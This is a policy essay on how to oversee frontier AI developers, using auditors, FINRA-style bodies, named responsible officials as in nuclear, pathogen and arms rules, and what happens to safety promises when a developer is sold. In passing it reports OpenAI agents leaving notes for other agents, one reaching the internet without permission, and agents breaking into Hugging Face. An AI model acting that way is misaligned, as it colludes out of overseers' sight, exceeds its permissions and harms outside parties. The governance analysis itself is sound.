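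METR has worked under both tighter and looser terms. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In August, METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, could publish embarrassing details of what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack, but their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

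No embedded evaluator is known to have the right to halt a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Developers could easily improve this by sending every report, unredacted, directly to a body that can act on it. At OpenAI, this would be the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

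### Audits that the law requires

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from January 2028 satisfy more of the CFIUS test than the accord does. Developers must file the audit report with the state, so officials can check that an audit took place and go to court if it did not. But the fines are small for companies this large, and neither the auditor nor the state can use the law to stop a dangerous model.

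California's legislators have considered bills to supervise AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. Another bill, SB 813, would let the attorney general approve private organisations that certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

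A reward of this kind might attract developers that a small fine would not deter. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. The attorney general would have to withdraw approval from bad certifiers, and would need enough experts to recognise them.

A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom went further in November, proposing independent monitors inside AI companies and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. Australia's government also announced in November that it would legislate to make frontier developers allow independent evaluations, backed by a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory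 AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law.

### Can a paid auditor be independent?

| Overseer | Chosen by | Paid by | Access | Findings go to | Can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the accord | The developer | Not specified | Not specified | A board committee | No |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Like an employee's, but details were unsettled in October | Unsettled in October | No known power |
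| The four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Varies; METR has traditionally taken no fees from developers | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI, and the public after any redactions | No known power |
| Auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Depends on the statute and the contract | The developer and the state | No |

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on its client. Faculty's position is especially awkward because its parent, Accenture, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should embed with a developer while doing other significant business with it. Goodfire could be tempted by the prospect of being acquired, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down.

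Nonprofits may also be reluctant to offend a developer. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, claims that many safety groups privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but would not sign it because they feared losing relationships or funding. He did not name the groups, so the claim is hard to check.

One argument for letting developers pay their auditors is that few people outside the industry know enough to audit a frontier model. Another is that listed companies pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants work under rules that AI auditors lack. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress required independent directors to hire the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to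 the same client, and created a public board to inspect them. Developers could copy the first two rules immediately by letting their board committee choose an auditor that does no other work for the company.

Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecks would be harder for AI because checking a model is less straightforward than measuring smoke, but developers could still pay into a common fund.

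### Why brokers obey FINRA

Several proposals for an AI regulator copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American securities brokers. FINRA's members fund it, as AI developers would fund the AI regulator, but it has much more power than a company's auditor.

Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can demand records and testimony from its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

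The penalties work because membership is compulsory. A broker that could resign and keep trading would have little reason to pay a fine. The SEC's supervision protects brokers from unfair treatment by a body their competitors help to fund and run, and the Constitution may also require it. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body cannot exercise that much government power without supervision.

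In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. The US government would back it, and independent experts would make up a majority of its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with a statutory power to block unsafe models.

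Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

| What makes FINRA binding | Hassabis's proposal | The Standards Authority, as reported |
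|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Voluntary at first, then a required test for US release | No known requirement to join |
| Power to discipline members | Failing the test would eventually block a release | Not set out |
| A public supervisor | Government backing, details undecided | None |

The Standards Authority therefore resembles FINRA mostly in its tasks. Its members could sign contracts that let it fine them, but a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. It might also gain influence if, for example, banks refused to buy models without its certificate or Illinois accepted only auditors the Authority had certified. The banks and the state would be imposing those sanctions, and either could stop relying on the Authority if its standards became too weak.

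### Would the largest developers write rules against their rivals?

The founders could use the Standards Authority against smaller competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, opposes letting AI companies form a "safety cartel", according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware. A test that costs $20 million is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a start-up. The founders could also write standards that are almost impossible to meet for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

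American developers have a commercial reason to call for a slower pace of AI development. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of the open models are Chinese and cost less. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the calls come just as these competitors undercut the American developers.

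Commercial motives do not make the safety concerns false. Loke and von Thun accept that many people in the industry hold these concerns sincerely. Open-weight models also carry a real risk, because users can remove the training that makes the models refuse dangerous requests. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems from his tests, which answers part of the objection. A start-up that built a frontier model would presumably lose the exemption, however.

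A public supervisor would better protect developers outside the Standards Authority. When FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC normally publishes it and invites comments, so a small broker can object before the rule takes effect. An outside developer would have no such right unless the Authority's founders granted it. The developer could sue under competition law if the founders conspired to exclude it, but lawsuits are slow and expensive. Competition law could also make the founders wary of useful agreements, such as jointly delaying a dangerous kind of training, because rivals who agree to hold back products may look like a cartel even when their reasons are good.

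The three companies originally wanted federal oversight for the Authority, according to Stan's account. The plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies' interest in oversight makes it less likely that they designed the Authority to escape supervision. It does not settle what rules they would write, because incumbents sometimes welcome regulation that their rivals cannot afford to comply with.

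## How nuclear, pathogen and defence rules name the person responsible

The frontier-AI statutes and the White House accord put their main duties on companies. Older federal rules for nuclear plants, dangerous pathogens, classified contracts and arms exports also hold specific people inside the company responsible. Those people can lose a licence or clearance, or go to prison, if they fail to meet their duties.

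### A nuclear plant's licence and the people who work under it

Running a commercial reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company that holds the licence, called the licensee, must obey its conditions, including "technical specifications" that limit how the plant may run. If an emergency cooling pump breaks, the licensee typically has a few days to repair it before it must shut the plant down. The regulator and the company therefore decide many of the conditions for a shutdown before anyone is under pressure to keep running. OpenAI's safety framework also has thresholds, but OpenAI set them itself.

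Only people with their own NRC licences, or trainees under supervision, may work a reactor's controls. Candidates must pass a written exam, an operating test and a medical check. At least one senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. Under NRC-endorsed standards, plant procedures authorise operators to shut the reactor down if they think it is unsafe, without calling the chief executive first.

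The NRC also stations resident inspectors at every plant. An NRC inspection report (2004) lists three at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Resident inspectors can go almost anywhere on the site without warning. They cannot normally order a shutdown, so they must persuade their superiors at the NRC to do it. But unlike the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, they are government employees, and the plant has no say in who they are or what they report.

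### Directors who must report defects

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gives directors and "responsible officers" a personal duty to report safety defects. *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a responsible officer as a president, vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the regulated work. A director or responsible officer who receives information that reasonably indicates a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unless he knows that someone already has. He can ask a colleague to send the notice but remains responsible for it.

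The duty also covers firms that supply safety equipment. Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer documents a possible defect on 1 March. The firm has until 30 April to finish evaluating it or send the NRC an interim report. If the defect is real, the firm must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report.

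The pump manufacturer's timetable would be too slow for some AI incidents. An OpenAI agent left the first known note for other agents on 12 May 2026, and agents began breaking into Hugging Face 60 days later, on 11 July. A company following that timetable could still have been evaluating the note when the attack began. Operating nuclear plants must report much sooner, within an hour for some emergencies, and a report under those rules also satisfies the directors' personal duty.

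A director risks a fine under section 206 only if he "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC. A wilful violation can also be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Directors who never hear of a defect are therefore unlikely to be punished, which could tempt them not to ask. The regulations address this by requiring the firm to have procedures for informing directors, and the NRC can check the firm's records.

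### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant, run by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy, shows how these safeguards can fail. The reactor's control rods passed through nozzles in its steel lid. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC told operators to inspect theirs by 31 December or justify running for longer. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the subsidiary sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough to let it wait for a shutdown planned for early 2002. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but they accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February.

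After the shutdown, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through 165 mm of carbon steel, leaving 6.35 mm of stainless steel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

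The subsidiary admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million in return for deferred prosecution, a record for the nuclear industry, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The NRC had separately fined it $5.45 million.

A jury convicted David Geisen, the plant's manager of design engineering, of making false statements and concealing information. His captions for inspection photographs failed to mention "mountains" of boric acid on the lid. The Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) reports that he was sentenced to four months of home confinement, 200 hours of community service, a $7,500 fine and three years' probation. During probation he could not work for any company with an NRC licence. The jury acquitted a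 contractor, Rodney Cook. The department's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008) reports that another jury later convicted Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer. A fourth man, the design engineer Prasoon Goyal, reached an agreement to defer his prosecution.

The NRC (2006) had also barred Geisen from licensed work, but its licensing board overturned the order in 2009. The NRC (2010) upheld the board's decision, even though his conviction stood. The two outcomes are compatible because the jury could convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth, whereas the NRC's staff had accused him of knowing it.

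### Did the individual duty work?

Section 206 did little at Davis-Besse, where prosecutors relied on general laws against lying to the government and none of the four people they pursued was a director or senior executive. Siemaszko said his managers had rejected his calls to clean the reactor and wrongly fired him, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. The jury convicted him, but if he was right about his managers, the people with a personal duty to report may never have received the information.

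Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC team found evidence of corrosion had existed by 1998. GAO concluded that the resident inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognising their importance, and had not fully passed on what they knew. Although the NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report did not give a balanced view of its actions, having an inspector on the site was clearly not enough.

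The licence was more effective, but only after the hole had appeared. The NRC kept the plant shut until March 2004, and FirstEnergy spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity, more than 20 times the criminal settlement. The risk of losing two years of production gives a utility a strong reason to find such damage early, whether or not its engineers are punished.

Senior people can also contest personal penalties more easily than a company can restart a closed plant. In 2020 the NRC barred Joseph Shea, a former vice-president of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), from licensed work for five years in a case about retaliation against employees, according to Conner & Winters' *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness*. Within three months a licensing board ruled that the ban should not take effect immediately, according to the NRC's *Memorandum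 and Order* (2020). The NRC later withdrew its related case against the TVA, according to *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* by Pillsbury, the TVA's law firm.

### The official a pathogen laboratory cannot do without

A laboratory needs a federal certificate to keep Ebola virus, anthrax or any other organism or toxin on the government's list of "select agents". Title 42, Part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the laboratory to appoint a Responsible Official with authority to act on its behalf. The official must be physically present at the laboratory, arrange yearly inspections of every registered room and make sure staff correct any faults.

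The FBI checks the Responsible Official and every scientist with access to the material. At a private company, it also checks anyone who owns at least half of the business. The official's name appears on an application that the government can reject, whereas an AI developer can appoint anyone it likes as head of safety.

If the Responsible Official leaves, the laboratory must tell the government immediately. It can keep using its select agents only if it appoints a government-approved replacement. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* allows only one Responsible Official at a time, but laboratories can have approved alternates ready.

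It is less clear whether the official can stop an experiment that the laboratory's director wants to continue. The Federal Select Agent Program expects her to have "direct input" into changes to operations, staff and facilities, which is less than an explicit veto. But she must ensure compliance with the rules and would be hard to replace quickly if she resigned, so the director will probably take her objections seriously.

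The government can inspect a select-agent laboratory without warning and suspend its certificate when necessary to protect public health, even if nobody has broken a rule. The laboratory must then immediately stop all use of the agents, secure them and follow instructions on what to do with them. In 2007 the government suspended all select-agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a researcher had caught brucellosis in the laboratory. The university later paid $1 million.

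### Classified contracts and arms exports

A company that holds classified information must name a senior management official, a facility security officer and someone to run a programme against insider threats. One person may do more than one of these jobs. The senior management official is usually the chief executive or majority owner, according to Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*. The security officer manages day-to-day protection of the classified information.

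The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* requires all of these officials to have a security clearance at the facility's level and, except in unusual cases, to be US citizens. The senior management official cannot delegate accountability for the facility. Once a year, this official must certify in writing that the company has inspected itself, told its other key managers the results and corrected the problems. A chief executive who signs this without reading the inspection report risks prosecution, because knowingly making a false statement to the government is a crime.

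Directors and owners who can influence classified work must normally have clearances too, but the government may allow the board to formally exclude them from classified information instead. An investor without a clearance can therefore own much of a company and not know what some of its engineers are doing. The rules on foreign ownership, covered in the later section on approving a new owner, add further barriers.

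The protection covers only the government's secrets. If an AI developer holds a classified contract, its security officer can control who reads the Pentagon's documents, but these rules give her no authority over the developer's commercial training runs.

The State Department requires an "empowered official" to sign applications for arms exports. Under a rule it published in 2022, the official must be an employee with authority over policy or management who understands the export laws and the penalties for breaking them. The official may investigate any part of a proposed export and may refuse to sign the application, and the company must not punish him for refusing.

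If a missile manufacturer's only empowered official refuses to sign an export licence application, the company cannot apply, and exporting without a required licence is a crime. The company could appoint a second official who is more willing to sign. But the first official's objection might by then be in an email, and the second would know that investigators could find it. The official's power also covers only exports, so he can block the sale of a missile to a foreign army but not the decision to build it.

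The rule would not have helped in June 2026, when the government restricted two Anthropic models under the Commerce Department's export controls. Those controls cover dual-use goods and do not require an empowered official.

### The named people side by side

| Person | Vetting | Can this person stop work? | Reports to | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed reactor operator | NRC exam, operating test and medical check | Yes, by shutting down the reactor | Plant managers | Loss of licence; prosecution for a wilful violation |
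| Nuclear director or responsible officer | None for this duty | Only through ordinary company authority | The NRC, about defects | Fine for knowingly failing to report; prison for a wilful violation |
| Pathogen Responsible Official | FBI security check and government approval | Has authority to ensure compliance, but no explicit veto | The federal select-agent programme | Civil fine; loss of approval |
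| Senior management official | Citizenship and a clearance | Yes, for classified work | The government's security agency, with a yearly certificate | Loss of clearance; prosecution for a false certificate |
| Facility security officer | Citizenship and a clearance | Directs security measures | The senior management official and the security agency | Loss of clearance |
| Empowered official for arms exports | US person whom the company chooses | Can refuse to apply for an export licence | The company; signs applications to the State Department | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation |

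The Code of Federal Regulations' *Past violations* also generally prevents the State Department from giving arms export licences to people convicted of certain crimes.

### The same rules in an AI company

Some of these duties would have helped before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has not said who received its on-call staff's advice on 27 June to let the hacking test continue. In a nuclear control room, a licensed senior operator would have been on duty with clear authority to stop operations, so nobody would have had to work out afterwards whose decision it was.

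The pathogen rules would have required a quicker report. A laboratory must tell the government immediately if a select agent escapes its main containment barriers, whether or not anybody falls ill. It must report a theft even if it has already recovered the material. Under California's SB 53, developers may not have to report a model's escape if nobody is killed or injured. An AI rule equivalent to the pathogen rules would require a developer to report as soon as an agent reached the internet without permission, which had happened at OpenAI by 26 May.

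Pathogen and nuclear rules control physical objects, which stay where they are unless someone moves them. If a regulator revokes a nuclear plant's licence, the reactor sits idle behind a fence. But a trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which a thief could copy over the internet without removing the original. If the developer had already published the weights, an order to stop using them would reach few of the people who had downloaded them.

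Pathogens are a closer match to model weights than reactors are, because a thief who steals a small sample can grow more, just as stolen weights can be copied. The select-agent rules therefore require laboratories to keep inventories and vet everyone with access to the material. Developers could do the same for weights, which would make theft less likely but would not help after a leak.

Deciding which models are dangerous is also harder. A laboratory can look up anthrax on a list of controlled pathogens, and a reactor operator can read the temperature. A model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions people give it, and tests may miss some of them. OpenAI, for example, has admitted that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long periods. Lawmakers have avoided the problem by counting the computing operations used in training, but that count is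 a better measure of how much work went into training a model than of how dangerous the model is.

Under the pathogen rules, the government can exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption ends if a scientist restores the strain's ability to cause disease. A law on AI could similarly exempt a harmless model until someone gave it a dangerous ability through further training, but the regulator would need a test to detect the change.

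Finally, American AI developers are not federally licensed. Geisen could not work for any NRC licensee during his probation, which ruled out every commercial reactor in the country. An AI manager who misled California's regulators could probably start work at a rival developer immediately.

### What makes AI easier to supervise

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect these chips, count them and deny access to them, partly because few companies make the most advanced ones. They also warned that better algorithms can reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

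There are also few frontier developers to watch. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at more than 50 sites, so the government could presumably find enough people for half a dozen AI companies, although it would have to compete with those companies for experts. Inspectors would need access to a developer's records as well as its buildings, because a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are training a model to do.

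Governments can spot the development of a powerful model most easily during training, when it needs a large site. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a thief could use a stolen one without building a site that is easy to spot. This is a good reason to apply the strictest checks during training and to have a person with authority to stop work at that stage, though most current rules focus on release.

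### Proposals for AI licences, and their critics

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for something like the nuclear model, with an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing or even training frontier models. They pointed out that governments already license air travel and power generation, but accepted that licences could burden innovation and favour established companies. The MONITOR Act now takes up the same idea.

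Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would not keep dangerous models out of circulation for long, because training keeps getting cheaper. They also feared it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so one flaw could cause problems everywhere.

The cost argument is strong for older capabilities but weaker for the newest ones. Each year it gets cheaper to match the previous year's best model, but building a more advanced one still takes an enormous budget. A licence could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability long enough for banks and hospitals to fix their software. If open-weight models are only about four months behind, as Mozilla has estimated, the delay would be short, and the regulator would have to act much faster than the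 NRC usually does.

California came closer to naming a responsible person in 2024. Its SB 1047 would have required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement that the company was complying with the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he approved the following year, left out the signature requirement.

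Personal duties also have drawbacks. A company might give the job to a junior employee who would make a convenient scapegoat, or experienced people might refuse it. The rules for classified contracts address the first problem by giving the duty to the person with ultimate authority over the facility. The second is harder to solve, though protection against retaliation and a clear right to refuse would make the job more attractive.

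A state could copy the empowered official's right to refuse without creating a licence or measuring any model's capability. Suppose a law required a senior officer at Larkfield, the invented developer, to sign a statement that she had read the test results and that the promised safeguards were working before each large training run could begin. If she refused, Larkfield could ask another officer to sign, but if the model later escaped, he would have to explain why he had signed after she refused.

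## What happens to duties and promises when a developer is sold

Larkfield's senior officer could refuse to sign off on a dangerous training run, but a new owner could replace her and the directors who appointed her. The form of the sale largely determines whether the new owner takes on the previous owner's duties and promises.

### Four ways to buy one model

Suppose in May 2027 Pellworth, an invented cloud-computing company, wants Larkfield's best model. Larkfield has a contract with a hospital chain and an export licence for a foreign customer, and it is being sued by the payroll company its model broke into. It has also published a safety framework, set up a board safety committee, and pledged never to supply autonomous weapons.

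Pellworth could buy Larkfield's shares or merge with it. After a share purchase, Larkfield is still the same legal person, and in a merger the surviving company takes over everything both companies owed. The payroll company's lawsuit therefore continues, and so does the hospital contract, unless a clause lets the hospitals leave after a change of control. The safety committee also continues until Pellworth's new directors vote to abolish it.

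Pellworth could instead buy only some assets, such as the model's weights and the code that runs it. It would then choose which debts to take on, and would probably not take on the lawsuit. Courts don't usually make a buyer of assets pay the seller's debts, but they can if the deal was a merger in all but name or an attempt to cheat creditors. The hospital contract transfers only if its terms allow this or the hospitals agree, and the export licence transfers only if the Commerce Department approves.

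A cheaper option might be to buy a licence to copy the weights and then offer jobs to Larkfield's researchers. California law generally voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so Larkfield could do little to keep them. Larkfield would still have its name, its lawsuit and its promises, but it might have nobody left to carry out the safety tests.

Finally, control can change without a sale of the business if special voting shares pass to a new holder or expire. Larkfield would still have the same duties and contracts, but different people would choose the directors who decide whether to keep its promises.

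| | Shares or merger | Assets | Licence and hiring | Special voting shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Continue, unless a clause ends them | Move if the terms allow it or the other side agrees | Stay with the seller | Continue, unless a clause ends them |
| Liabilities | Continue | Usually stay with the seller | Usually stay with the seller | Continue |
| Export licence | Continues | Moves only with government approval | Stays with the seller | Continues |
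| Framework, committee and pledge | Continue until the new directors change them | Do not bind the buyer | Do not bind the buyer | Continue until the new directors change them |

The framework is the hardest of Larkfield's three promises to drop quietly. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The justification does not have to be good, so Pellworth could lawfully weaken the framework by saying that the old version was too strict.

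Consumer law might protect the pledge on weapons, though no frontier-AI statute does. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after the sale, and that breaking them could be deceptive. The same reasoning could cover a customer who chose Larkfield because of its pledge, but it would not stop Pellworth from announcing a new policy for future customers.

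### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft got most of what it wanted from Inflection, a chatbot developer, in March 2024 by licensing its models and hiring its staff. It hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to the models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

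Inflection was a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors had a duty to weigh the public's interests against profit. The researchers moved to Microsoft, whose directors had no such duty, without anyone voting to remove it from Inflection's charter. Inflection had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would have its models tested before release. Little was lost in this case because Microsoft had made the same promise, but a buyer that had promised nothing could have hired the same people.

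### The same offer under three sets of rules

Larkfield is an ordinary company, so its board and the holders of a majority of its votes could approve a merger. If Larkfield had OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules, Pellworth would need more people to agree. The table leaves out the approvals that every Delaware company needs.

| | With OpenAI's terms | With Anthropic's charter | Ordinary company |
|---|---|---|---|
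| Merger | The foundation's written approval, after 21 days' notice to California's attorney general | The founders, and at least one director whom the trust chose if all seven vote | Nothing more |
| Sale of the weights | The foundation's approval if the assets are material | Notice to the trust, under the pre-IPO charter | Nothing more |
| Licence and hiring | The foundation's approval if this amounts to a sale of material assets | Probably notice to the trust, under the pre-IPO charter | Nothing more |
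| Special voting shares | The foundation's decision, after 21 days' notice | The trust or the founders, depending on the share | None exist |

OpenAI's terms offer their strongest protection against a merger. A merger can normally convert every share into cash, including a special share that elects directors. The California Department of Justice memorandum addresses this by requiring the OpenAI Foundation's approval for any change that would disproportionately harm its Class N shares, "including by way of merger".

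The terms give weaker protection against a licence. The Foundation must approve a "Deemed Liquidation Event". In the model charter that many American start-ups use, this term covers an exclusive licence of substantially all the assets, so a non-exclusive licence like Microsoft's might not count. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still object that giving someone a copy of a dangerous model is a safety matter, but it could not stop the researchers from changing jobs.

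The memorandum also lets OpenAI issue Class B voting stock to pay for an acquisition without the Foundation's approval. If OpenAI increased its total number of shares by 30% this way, the Foundation's stake would shrink from 26% to 20%. Assuming one vote per share, investors could remove a director with about 83% of the votes not held by the Foundation, compared with 90% now.

At Anthropic, Pellworth could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would mostly gain votes if sold to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's prospectus, but the 49.9% limit would still apply. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company acknowledges its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer (a public offer to buy shareholders' stock) more difficult.

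It is harder to judge how well the trust's own share is protected. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which describes an older charter, found that changing the trust's powers required the votes of three quarters of the board. That would be six directors on today's seven-member board, including at least three of the trust's four. From November 2025, the change would also have needed 85% of the general vote or large majorities of several groups of shareholders. The trust was entitled to five days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with half of the voting power, which is very little time to replace directors who favour a sale.

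The founders' share can lapse even without a buyer. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that after the 90 days with too few founders, Anthropic waits another 450 days and then takes the share back without payment. An investor who already held most of the Class A stock would then gain control of general matters, though not of the board, about 18 months after the number of founders fell too low.

### Musk's offer for OpenAI

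Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI on 10 February 2025, before its restructuring. They made the offer to OpenAI's charity because it controlled the business. The charity's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

The directors of OpenAI's charity could refuse $97.4 billion if they believed that selling to a competitor would harm the mission, and they did not have to fear lawsuits from shareholders who wanted the money. The directors of an ordinary company may also reject a high offer, but they have to expect such lawsuits.

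The offer still made it harder for the charity to give up control cheaply. Once someone had offered $97.4 billion, the attorneys general could ask why the charity should accept less from its own investors. OpenAI later called the offer a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its business. It may have been, but the attorneys general could ask about the price even if the offer was insincere.

### What the attorney general can do in 21 days

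The OpenAI Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control. OpenAI needs that consent before it signs a merger agreement, so the attorney general should learn of the deal while its terms can still change. The notice requirement does not give him a veto, and if he does nothing for 21 days, the Foundation may consent.

Suppose the Foundation's lawyers email a notice of Pellworth's offer at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 June 2027. Under the memorandum, a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day, so the period starts on Monday 7 June and the Foundation could consent on 28 June at the earliest. If the lawyers have left out a material fact, such as a side agreement to dissolve the safety committee, the notice is incomplete and the period has not started. If they supply the agreement on 21 June, the earliest date for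 consent becomes 12 July.

During those three weeks, the attorney general can demand documents and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He would probably ask whether the price is fair to the charity, who will choose the directors after the sale, and whether the committee's power to halt a release will bind Pellworth. He could then offer not to object if Pellworth accepted conditions, much as he did with OpenAI in 2025.

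If Pellworth refused, the attorney general could ask a court to block the sale. He would have to persuade the judge that the Foundation's directors were probably about to breach their duties to the charity, and that waiting for a full trial would do too much harm. The second argument would be fairly easy to make in a sale of AI models, because even if a judge later ordered the buyer to return the shares, the judge could not be sure that the buyer had deleted every copy of the weights.

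Three weeks is a short time for such a review, given that Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring took about a year. The attorney general's best protection may be his right to complete information, since a dispute over missing information could give him more time than the notice period does. He can also still sue after the 21 days, so his silence would not amount to approval.

The notice requirement covers a change of control, a change to the mission, a weakening of the Class N shares and a move out of California, but it does not mention a sale of assets. OpenAI could argue that selling or licensing its best model requires no notice, as long as the Foundation still chooses the directors. The attorney general could still sue under charity law, but he might not learn of the deal until the news reports it.

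### Who is the regulated developer afterwards?

If Pellworth buys Larkfield's shares, Larkfield remains the regulated developer under SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Pellworth's revenue then counts towards SB 53's $500 million threshold, as SpaceX's income from rockets and satellites began to count when it bought xAI.

A sale of the weights is a harder case. SB 53 covers only companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to. Pellworth has never trained a model, so on a literal reading it could buy one of the world's most capable models without becoming a frontier developer. Larkfield would still be one, but it might no longer have the weights, the staff or any knowledge of what the model was doing.

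A court might reject this reading because it defeats the purpose of the law. New York's legislature tried to prevent the problem. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 transferred the duties to anyone who received all the rights to a model. Later amendments replaced much of that text with definitions modelled on California's. New York officials should at least learn when ownership of a model changes, because the developer must then file a new ownership statement.

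The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It is unclear whether this includes a company that buys a finished model and changes only the label. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

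If Larkfield used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model, Pellworth would become a provider by adding more than 10²⁶. That happens to be the point at which California would also treat Pellworth as a frontier developer. If Pellworth added only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, neither test would clearly apply, though that could be enough to remove the model's refusals or make it much better at hacking. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and when the Commission published them, it expected few modifiers to reach the threshold.

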